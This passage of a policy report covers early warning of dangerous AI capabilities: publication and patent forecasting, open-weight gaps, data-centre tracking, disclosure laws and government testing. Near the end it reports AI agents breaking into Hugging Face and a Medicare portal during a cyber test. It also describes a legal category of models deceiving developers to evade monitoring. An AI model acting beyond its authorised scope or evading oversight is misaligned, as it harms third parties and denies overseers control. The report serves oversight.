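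hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 1 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 25%.

This may look like a low bar, but Klavans and colleagues note that three-day forecasts of extreme weather commonly score somewhat lower.

BAE's system met that standard on patents. In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues calculated more than 200 indicators for each term from documents up to a given year, then checked whether use of the term had risen significantly three years later. Recall was 0.47 and precision 0.61 for Chinese patents. For English patents they report 0.49 and 0.52, and the second figure appears to be precision. They attribute the higher precision for Chinese patents to a larger share of prominent terms, which made a correct guess easier.

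The best single predictor was how much inventors were already using the term. Some language clues added information, especially phrases that showed people putting a technology to practical use. A supervisor could similarly look for papers in which researchers use an AI capability as a tool, not just papers that study it.

In one instructive failure, the system used data up to 2007 to forecast how often patents would mention ten computing terms in 2010. It gave quantum computing a score of zero because the term had rarely appeared in patents, even though more inventors were describing quantum computing as an invention than any of the other nine. The overall forecast hid the one indicator that had picked up something new.

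### How often CSET's forecasts were right

CSET funded Klavans and colleagues to forecast growth across all of science. They tried to predict which clusters of papers would grow exceptionally, meaning that a cluster's share of all publications would rise by more than 8% a year between its earlier peak and a date three years ahead. Their formula uses how recently the cluster peaked, how new its papers are, whether its authors have begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appear in leading journals.

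In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters grew exceptionally between 2014 and 2017. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Grew exceptionally | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast to grow** | 111 | 148 |
| **Not forecast to grow** | 61 | 2,941 |

Precision was 42.9% and recall was 64.5%. Since 5.3% of the clusters grew exceptionally, a forecast was about eight times as likely to be right as a random pick. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters grew as predicted, including software-defined networks and the internet of things.

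These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. Klavans and colleagues set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that grew, which nobody can know in advance. They also left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers, although a new field is likely to begin as a small cluster. With those clusters included, the forecasts did not reach the 25% benchmark in any year.

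The forecasts also did much worse in use. CSET built a version of the model into its public Map of Science, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that its precision was about 10%. In the data for the replacement model, just under 9% of clusters grew that fast. If the share was similar for the old model, its forecasts were hardly better than random picks. Even if fast growth was as rare as in the computing test, they were only about twice as good as random picks.

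The Observatory does not explain the drop, but Klavans and colleagues had warned of one possible cause. When software groups old papers using citations they received later, the test includes information that would not have been available at the time. The pandemic, which disrupted publishing, may also have contributed.

The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and the Observatory reports huge gains in predictive power. It tested the network on clusters held back from training but drawn from the same years as the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the network will predict in later years, when publishing habits may have changed. The network's current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can score them fully until 2029.

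Three years is a long time for a supervisor of frontier AI. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it will grow 512-fold (2⁹) over the forecast period. Growth in publications is also a poor guide to capability. An analyst who read the 2018 forecast of the ten fastest-growing AI topics would have learned that the field was booming, but not what it was about to produce. The list included image captioning, hate speech detection and word embedding. No entry was named after the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's large language models are based, though some of the listed clusters may have included papers about it.

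### What patents add, and why they come late

Patents show where companies expect to make money. An application names its inventors and usually the company behind it, and must describe how the invention works. Its claims define what the applicant wants to own. BAE's researchers found that a term's use by industrial applicants was a better guide to its future than its use by academic applicants. Supervisors can therefore use patents to see which companies are turning a line of research into products, including companies that rarely publish papers.

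Patent applications are of little use for timing, because patent offices generally publish them about 18 months after the first filing. The table uses the doubling times given earlier to show how much longer the tasks that AI can handle would become during that wait.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, whole period since 2019) | 7-fold |
| 4 months (working figure) | 23-fold |
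| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | about 70-fold |

At the working figure, if a developer filed a patent when its models could handle one-hour tasks, its models would be able to handle 23-hour tasks by the time the patent became public. The longest warning in the indicator sheet for network attacks was 16 months. A patent filed on the day of that warning would become public two months after the harm became possible.

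Much of what matters would not appear even then. A patent requires the owner to publish the invention in exchange for the exclusive right to use it. Developers often have good reason to keep training methods as trade secrets instead, because a rival could copy a published method inside its own data centre and the owner might never find out.

### Scanning with language models

Language models can now do some of the reading. The Observatory uses one of Google's Gemini models to write a title and a one-sentence summary for every cluster, based on the cluster's keywords and the titles of ten core papers. It then uses a second prompt to rewrite the summary in neutral language, and staff check some of the results by hand. The Observatory acknowledges that the model may still invent things, but does not publish an error rate.

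A manual check can miss many errors at this scale. If staff read 300 summaries and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 900 wrong summaries on the map. The most interesting clusters may also have the highest error rates, since a model has seen less text about new subjects.

Errors matter more when the model filters what a human sees. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 papers published in a month bear on a dangerous capability, and that a model flags 90% of relevant papers and 5% of the others. It will flag 18 relevant papers and 499 irrelevant ones. A second check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 25 and keep 16 of the relevant papers, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, which running the same model twice would not achieve. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such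 scanning in health and conservation, and a unit that scans for AI capabilities should measure its own.

Some researchers want software to judge which papers will matter. Radaelli and Lynch (2025) report in *The Statistical Validation of Innovation Lens* that their classifier predicts highly cited papers from 2010 to 2024 in computer science, physics and medicine. Both work for Innovation Lens, so an independent test would be useful. Citations also measure attention, so the classifier could predict them well and still miss a dangerous result that few people cite.

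A language model tested on old papers may pick out the important ones because its training data shows which became famous. If the model was trained on text from 2025, for example, that text probably includes accounts of the breakthroughs of 2022. Klavans and colleagues found the same kind of leak of future information in their clusters, but it is harder to remove from a language model. A fair test uses only papers published after the model's training data ends, and the testers must then wait to see what becomes of them.

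### When developers stop publishing

In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark assumed that AI research was open, observing that researchers' habit of posting preprints made the whole sector easy to analyse. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Red-hot topics in AI research* still calls the research culture remarkably open, but adds that parts of it may be starting to change.

Leading developers have been withholding research details for some time. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it almost triples in six. We can't tell from two cases how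 much developers withhold overall, but the details they hold back are among those a supervisor would most like to see.

The more likely developers are to publish a capability, the more a supervisor can infer from finding nothing published about it. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that some developer already has a certain capability. If developers publish such results 90% of the time, finding nothing in the literature should lower the estimate to about 4%. If they publish only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. A sound published result is just as informative when developers rarely publish.

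A lack of publications on a topic is more revealing when researchers used to publish on it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Supervisors can look for the same pattern by recording who publishes on each sensitive topic and noting when a developer's researchers stop without changing jobs. Commercial caution could also explain the change, so it is sensible to ask the developer why they stopped.

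The literature is still useful for following universities and developers that continue to publish. It also shows when outsiders have learned to reproduce a result that once required a leading laboratory, though code repositories and model downloads may show this sooner. Supervisors will need other sources for capabilities that first appear inside a closed laboratory.

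## Scanning open code, investment and computing capacity

A developer that publishes no papers still has to hire people, raise money and find electricity for its chips, and outsiders can see some of this. Other developers give away code and entire models. Supervisors can learn from open models what anyone can already do with AI, and from investment and construction who may soon be able to train larger models.

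### Open code and models

Programmers share AI code on sites such as GitHub and trained models on sites such as Hugging Face. A supervisor can count the changes to a project, the downloads of a model, and the models derived from it. These counts are available within hours or days, whereas a patent takes about 18 months to become public. Whittlestone and Clark suggested using public code to track abilities that matter for security, such as software that attacks other software, and to map which universities and companies work on them. They also saw larger training datasets as a sign of progress. In computer vision, for instance, companies had moved from training on millions of images to billions.

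Download counts mainly measure popularity. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a criminal group needs to download it only once. Anyone who wants a project to look important can also inflate its count with a script. Supervisors therefore do best to treat a high count as a reason to test the model or tool, which they can do without the developer's permission.

Derivative models also need testing, because people can make them without a large budget. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how to build new models by combining the parameters of existing ones, without further training. It used models from DeepSeek, which had released six with the same architecture by mid-2025, including one that specialised in proving theorems. A supervisor that tested only the first of these six would have missed any new capabilities in the later ones.

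### The open-weight gap as a countdown

The best closed models, which people can use only through their developers, have so far been ahead of the best open-weight ones. While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, developers can watch for misuse and ban users. They can't do this once an open-weight model has the same capability. A supervisor can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to estimate how much time remains before that happens.

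In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, and the gap would be six months if the open-weight model's main score had to be higher.

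AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks. On a simulated corporate network, it got only as far as one released almost seven months earlier.

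Suppose that banks need six months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and that a closed model capable of it comes out on 1 September. If the gap is four months, an open-weight model will be able to do the same by 1 January. The banks then have to start on 1 July, so the warning must come two months before the closed model's release. In general,

latest warning date = closed release date + gap − response time.

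The answer depends heavily on which estimate the supervisor uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer estimate for cyber capabilities, from October 2026, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

| Estimate | Gap | Latest warning if banks need 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general capability, May 2026 | 4 months | 2 months before release |
| Epoch, same data, stricter rule | 6 months | Day of release |
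| AISI, narrow cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 months | 2 months before release |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | Just under 7 months | Just under 1 month after release |
| Epoch, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Day of release to 1 month after |

Other estimates for cyber fall in the same range. Andrew Strait of AISI put the gap between open-source and frontier models at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*), and Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

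The true gap may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open models may also take longer to catch up on difficult tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American institutes tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on turning software flaws into working attacks, it failed the hardest levels and did far worse than the leading American models.

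A supervisor of banks should still plan for four months, since a late warning would do more harm than an early one. It should also measure the gap separately for each capability on its list, because averages hide a lot of variation. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of machine learning tasks. AISI cautions that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

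The countdown also depends on decisions by a few companies. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. The supervisor can ask the leading open-weight developers about their release plans and adjust its dates. A theft or leak of the weights would end the countdown immediately.

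Once a capability reaches open-weight models, it may also become cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

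### Attackers who do not wait, and banks that are slow

The simple countdown assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight release and that every bank takes exactly six months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows how to drop both assumptions. In the paper's model, a sophisticated attacker may steal the closed model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or find a foreign substitute. A head start helps defenders only if they finish before the attacker succeeds and before the public release.

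Let μ be the rate at which banks finish preparing, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the time until open release. If both events are equally likely to happen at any moment, a bank's chance of being ready in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If banks take six months on average, μ is 2 a year. Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95 a year, so attackers take just over a year on average. With a four-month gap and a warning on the day of the closed release, only 42% of banks would be ready in time. A warning two months earlier would raise that to 59%, if attackers cannot start before the release. To have 90% of banks ready, the supervisor would have to warn them about ten and a half months before the release.

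This model probably exaggerates how much banks differ, because some banks in it finish almost at once and others take years. But it shows that six months has to be the time the slowest important bank needs. If six months is only the average time banks need, many will not be ready.

### DeepSeek in December 2024

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave a month's public notice of an event that surprised markets and governments. In January 2024, it published its version of a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computing power by using only part of a model for each piece of text. On 20 November, it announced a preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite, and claimed mathematics scores comparable to those of OpenAI's two-month-old o1-preview.

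DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to leading closed models after 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could check the claimed performance. The report also said DeepSeek had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. An attentive reader could therefore have known before New Year that V3 was strong and that a reasoning model was on the way.

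DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek's app blocked on 30 January. The market reacted 32 days after V3 was released and 68 days after R1-Lite was announced.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, traces V3's design through earlier papers and concludes that the design did not come out of the blue, while acknowledging the benefit of hindsight. Many other designs published in 2024 led nowhere, so a supervisor could not have picked this one from the papers alone. The released weights were much better evidence. A supervisor that spent the first week after release testing V3 would have had results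 more than three weeks before the markets reacted.

The case also shows how a true number can mislead. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips over 55 days at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. That is about $2 per chip per hour, roughly a rental price. The estimate covers the final training run but not earlier research, failed experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with rivals' total budgets.

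The market reaction was a poor guide to what would happen next. Investors who sold Nvidia shares feared that developers would need fewer chips, but the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. R1 also attracted more attention than serious use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

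### Investment, acquisitions and hiring

Funding shows what investors expect. Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, two years before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. An analyst who noticed the purchase could have concluded that Google expected a lot from machine learning, but would have learned little about what the technology would achieve or when.

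Investors are often wrong, and some deals do not fit the usual categories. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Supervisors counting venture rounds would have taken Inflection for a future leader, and counting acquisitions would not have shown them the outcome, because Microsoft never bought the company. Neither count would have included DeepSeek, because a hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its work.

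Announced sums are usually larger than the money that has changed hands. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into service. Most of that sum depended on data centres that had not yet been built. The same money can also be counted twice in such deals, once as an investment in the developer and again when the developer buys the investor's chips.

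Capital spending figures are more reliable because listed companies have to publish accounts. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion in 2025, 84% more than in 2024, and cites projections of $600–700 billion for 2026. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the companies' plans for the year at about $725 billion. The 2025 figure includes offices, warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so it is an upper limit on what the four companies spent on AI infrastructure.

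A supervisor can compare announcements with what companies have built. Quartz reports that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, has about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Stargate's largest operating site, at Abilene in Texas, had 0.82 gigawatts of capacity. At Epoch's average cost of $38 billion a gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $31 billion. Other sites add to the total, but the difference shows why a supervisor should record announced, committed and spent money separately.

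A developer's hiring can show a change of direction before any product appears. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In a field that small, it is worth noticing when several specialists move to one company. But the reason for hiring may be unclear, since a developer that advertises for virologists may be building a biology product or testing its safeguards. Supervisors can find out most easily by asking the developer. They should rely on public or aggregated information where they can, because following named researchers raises privacy problems.

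### Finding data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment in November 2026, and Colossus 2 second, with 946 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Epoch finds sites through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, free images are clear enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling units, which help to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Analysts count the units and their fans, estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products, and calculate

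computing power in megawatts = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

Epoch then estimates the number of chips by dividing the electrical power available for computing by about 1.74 times the power each chip draws. The multiplier allows for the rest of the servers and the network. A site with 100 megawatts for computing and chips that draw one kilowatt each would hold about 57,000 chips. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers the type from records of the company's purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale.

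Permits can reveal plans earlier than images can. Data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications often give the number of buildings and the generators' capacity. But plans change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

Tracking data center construction gives long notice, since the largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power estimates are less precise than they appear. Epoch expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle means between about 740 and 1,450 megawatts. Colossus 2 could easily be larger than New Carlisle, so an alert should not depend on which site ranks first.

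Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips despite having no obvious external fans.

A supervisor who knew a site's exact size would still not know who uses it or for what. Epoch, for instance, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although the site belongs to a rival developer, SpaceXAI. A developer can also use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Supervisors can therefore use capacity to estimate how large a training run could be and to decide which developers to question, particularly where legal duties depend on the computing power used in training.

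### Research that needs few chips

Many of the ideas that improve AI come from experiments too small to detect from outside. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett of the new techniques used in two leading models, including DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed around half of these techniques with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A server with eight such chips draws about 10 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of the roughly 100 megawatts at which Epoch usually starts to track a site. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

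A search for large data centres can also miss the final training run. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have drawn about 2.5 megawatts. Epoch uses a lower threshold outside the United States, but a cluster that size would still be easy to miss. Epoch estimates that training V3 took about a sixth of the computing power used for GPT-4, yet V3 scores higher on Epoch's index, so a supervisor that judged developers by the size of their data centres would have underestimated DeepSeek.

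Computing data is still useful when developers begin with small experiments. According to Scher, many ideas that work on a few chips fail at larger scale, so developers have to test the promising ones on much bigger clusters, which are easier to detect. Computing data therefore helps supervisors spot new frontier models, but not better tools for an existing model or derivatives built from open weights. For those, supervisors have to rely on public code and their own tests.

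### Comparing the sources

The ratings for manipulation below are rough judgements. They reflect how cheaply a company could mislead a supervisor that relied on that source alone.

| Source | Delay | Coverage | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository activity and downloads | Hours to days | Public projects only | Easy, because scripts can inflate counts |
| Open-weight releases | Days to weeks, for testing | Published models, but no closed ones | Moderate, because developers can train for public benchmarks; harder with private tests |
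| Venture rounds | Days to months after the deal | Misses developers that fund themselves | Easy, because headline sums can include conditional payments |
| Capital spending | One to four months | Listed companies, with AI and other spending mixed | Hard for past spending, easy for plans |
| Acquisitions and hiring | Days, for announced deals and job adverts | Misses quiet hires and unusual deals | Moderate, because adverts need not lead to jobs |
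| Chip purchases | About three months | Shows buyers better than users | Moderate, because resellers can hide the buyer |
| Building and power permits | Often public months before a site opens | Depends on local rules, weaker outside the US | Moderate, because plans can change and subsidiaries can apply |
| Satellite images | Days to weeks, with building work visible long before opening | Large sites; Epoch's database, which also uses other sources, holds about 46% of world AI capacity | Hard for large sites, easy for small clusters |

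## Developer disclosures and government testing

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer has, but they cannot see what its unreleased models can do. A supervisor has to learn this from the developer's reports and from tests the supervisor runs itself. By December 2026, several laws required developers to report, but testing before release still depended mostly on their consent. Developers' reports also often come too late to serve as a warning.

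### Who must tell whom, and when

| | Who reports | To whom | What | When | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Developers of the largest general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | That a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it; serious incidents; documents on request | Within two weeks; incidents without undue delay | Duties apply; enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026 |
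| **California, SB 53** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services and the public | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use; a public report on each new model | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; summaries every three months; public report by release | In force since 1 January 2026 |
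| **New York, RAISE Act** | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Signed in final form; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **US Executive Order 14409** | Developers that volunteer | Federal government | Access to models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Framework finished in August 2026; still unpublished on 10 September |

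The EU's notice can come earliest. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and the two weeks start as soon as a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission may hear of a model before it exists. The notice only has to show that the model crosses the threshold, but the Commission can then demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself. A scientific panel can also send the Commission "qualified alerts" about particular models.

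Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law on frontier AI safety. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. A report published on release day gives supervisors no advance warning about that model, but it can help them prepare for the open-weight models that follow.

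SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Only this category gives early warning, because the others apply after harm has occurred.

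New York's deadline for reporting AI incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the final version of the act gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so from January it will both receive reports of AI incidents and oversee some of the firms that may have to act on them.

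Thresholds based on computing power can miss capable models. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a fragment of text). DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can also designate models below its threshold, but it has to identify them first.

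### Thirty days of access

The American federal government relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of cyber capability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order sets up no similar review for biological capabilities.

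An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because developers could comply without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also wrote that the review was meant for models with a significant jump in cyber capability, not incremental versions. A supervisor that follows this rule could miss small gains that add up to a large one.

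The shorter window leaves much less lead time. If banks need six months to prepare and the open-weight gap is four months, the warning must go out two months before the closed release. With 90 days of access, the government would have about a month to test the model and warn the banks. With 30 days, it can meet the deadline only if the trusted partners have exclusive access for at least another month plus the time needed for testing.

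Supervisors outside the process know little about how it works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A bank supervisor that hears nothing about a new model cannot tell whether the model passed the tests, fell below the threshold or was never tested.

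The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would take some of the 30 days, so a supervisor would do better to have the centres validate the tests before a model arrives.

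### Models that stay inside the developer

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. An unreleased model can still cause harm, because someone may steal it or it may attack outside systems during a test. Yet most of the duties above depend on release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. The 30 days in the American order are also counted back from a planned release. The EU's main duties apply to models on the market, so it is debatable whether they cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

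California has done the most to close this gap. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers decide what to assess, and the summaries are due every three months unless a developer specifies another reasonable schedule. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7) between quarterly summaries.

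The summaries are confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed these assessments from public disclosure. The law restricts access to officials who specifically need the information. It expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. A supervisor in Washington or London therefore can't count on seeing them.

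Congress may add to these rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, that would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Until such a law passes, a supervisor can ask developers to report when staff begin using a new model internally and to share the test results they have at that point.

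### Two late reports in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A supervisor relying on OpenAI for news could not have learned the cause until at least nine days after the attack began.

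Reporting deadlines would not have shortened that delay, because California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the attack met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it. A 72-hour limit that also ran from discovery would have expired on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Supervisors should also ask how quickly developers can detect what their agents are doing. The victim knew about the attack first, so supervisors also need a way for victims to report incidents. SB 53 provides one by letting members of the public report them.

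The other delay was longer, at least two months. In September, OpenAI told Australia that a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. None of the rules in the table gives Australia a right to be told of such an incident, because each names only authorities in its own jurisdiction. Supervisors in countries without a major developer will need agreements with developers or with the authorities that receive developers' reports.

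### From finder to defender

A prompt report helps only if it reaches an office that can act on it. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a way to pass on reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could threaten public safety but may also help to protect it. The proposal adapts a cybersecurity practice in which a researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, before the public finds out.

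Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into a common type of hospital software. In this scheme the testers are the finders, though a government evaluator or an independent researcher could also be one. They send their evidence to a coordinator, a government office that receives reports, sorts them by urgency and decides who needs to see them. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put this office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

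The coordinator passes the report to the working group for that type of risk. Each group includes government agencies, companies and civil society, and the agency with the most relevant expertise leads it. The Energy Department, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons. The group checks whether the threat is real and draws up a response. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the matter goes to the President and the National Security Council.

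Finally, the defenders act. In the hospital example, the developer could restrict access to the model while the software's maker uses it to find and fix the flaws. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

This scheme could give earlier warning than incident reporting, because a finder can report a capability before anyone has used it. Its weak point is the definition of what to report. If that is vague, cautious developers may report everything and others nothing. Kraprayoon and colleagues planned for 15 staff and 100 to 1,000 reports a year, so at the upper end each employee would handle a new report every three or four working days. A supervisor can make the definition less vague by using the triggers on its indicator sheets as reporting thresholds.

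The plan also depended on an order by President Biden that required developers to report test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a new administration might end that requirement, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Executive Order 14409 has since created a clearinghouse under the Treasury that resembles the proposed coordinator, but it handles software flaws rather than reports of new capabilities and covers only cybersecurity.

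### How the UK institute tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although it had no power to demand access. Its methods range from quick automated questions to experiments with people, and its work on biology shows what each method adds.

The institute begins with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% above the human baseline, which in biology means a score of about 61% (0.38 × 1.6). The questions are easy to repeat for every new model, but a high score shows knowledge, not the ability to carry out an experiment.

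The next step is to ask a model for complete laboratory instructions. Grading models score the instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. To check the grading, the institute had some of the instructions tried in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024.

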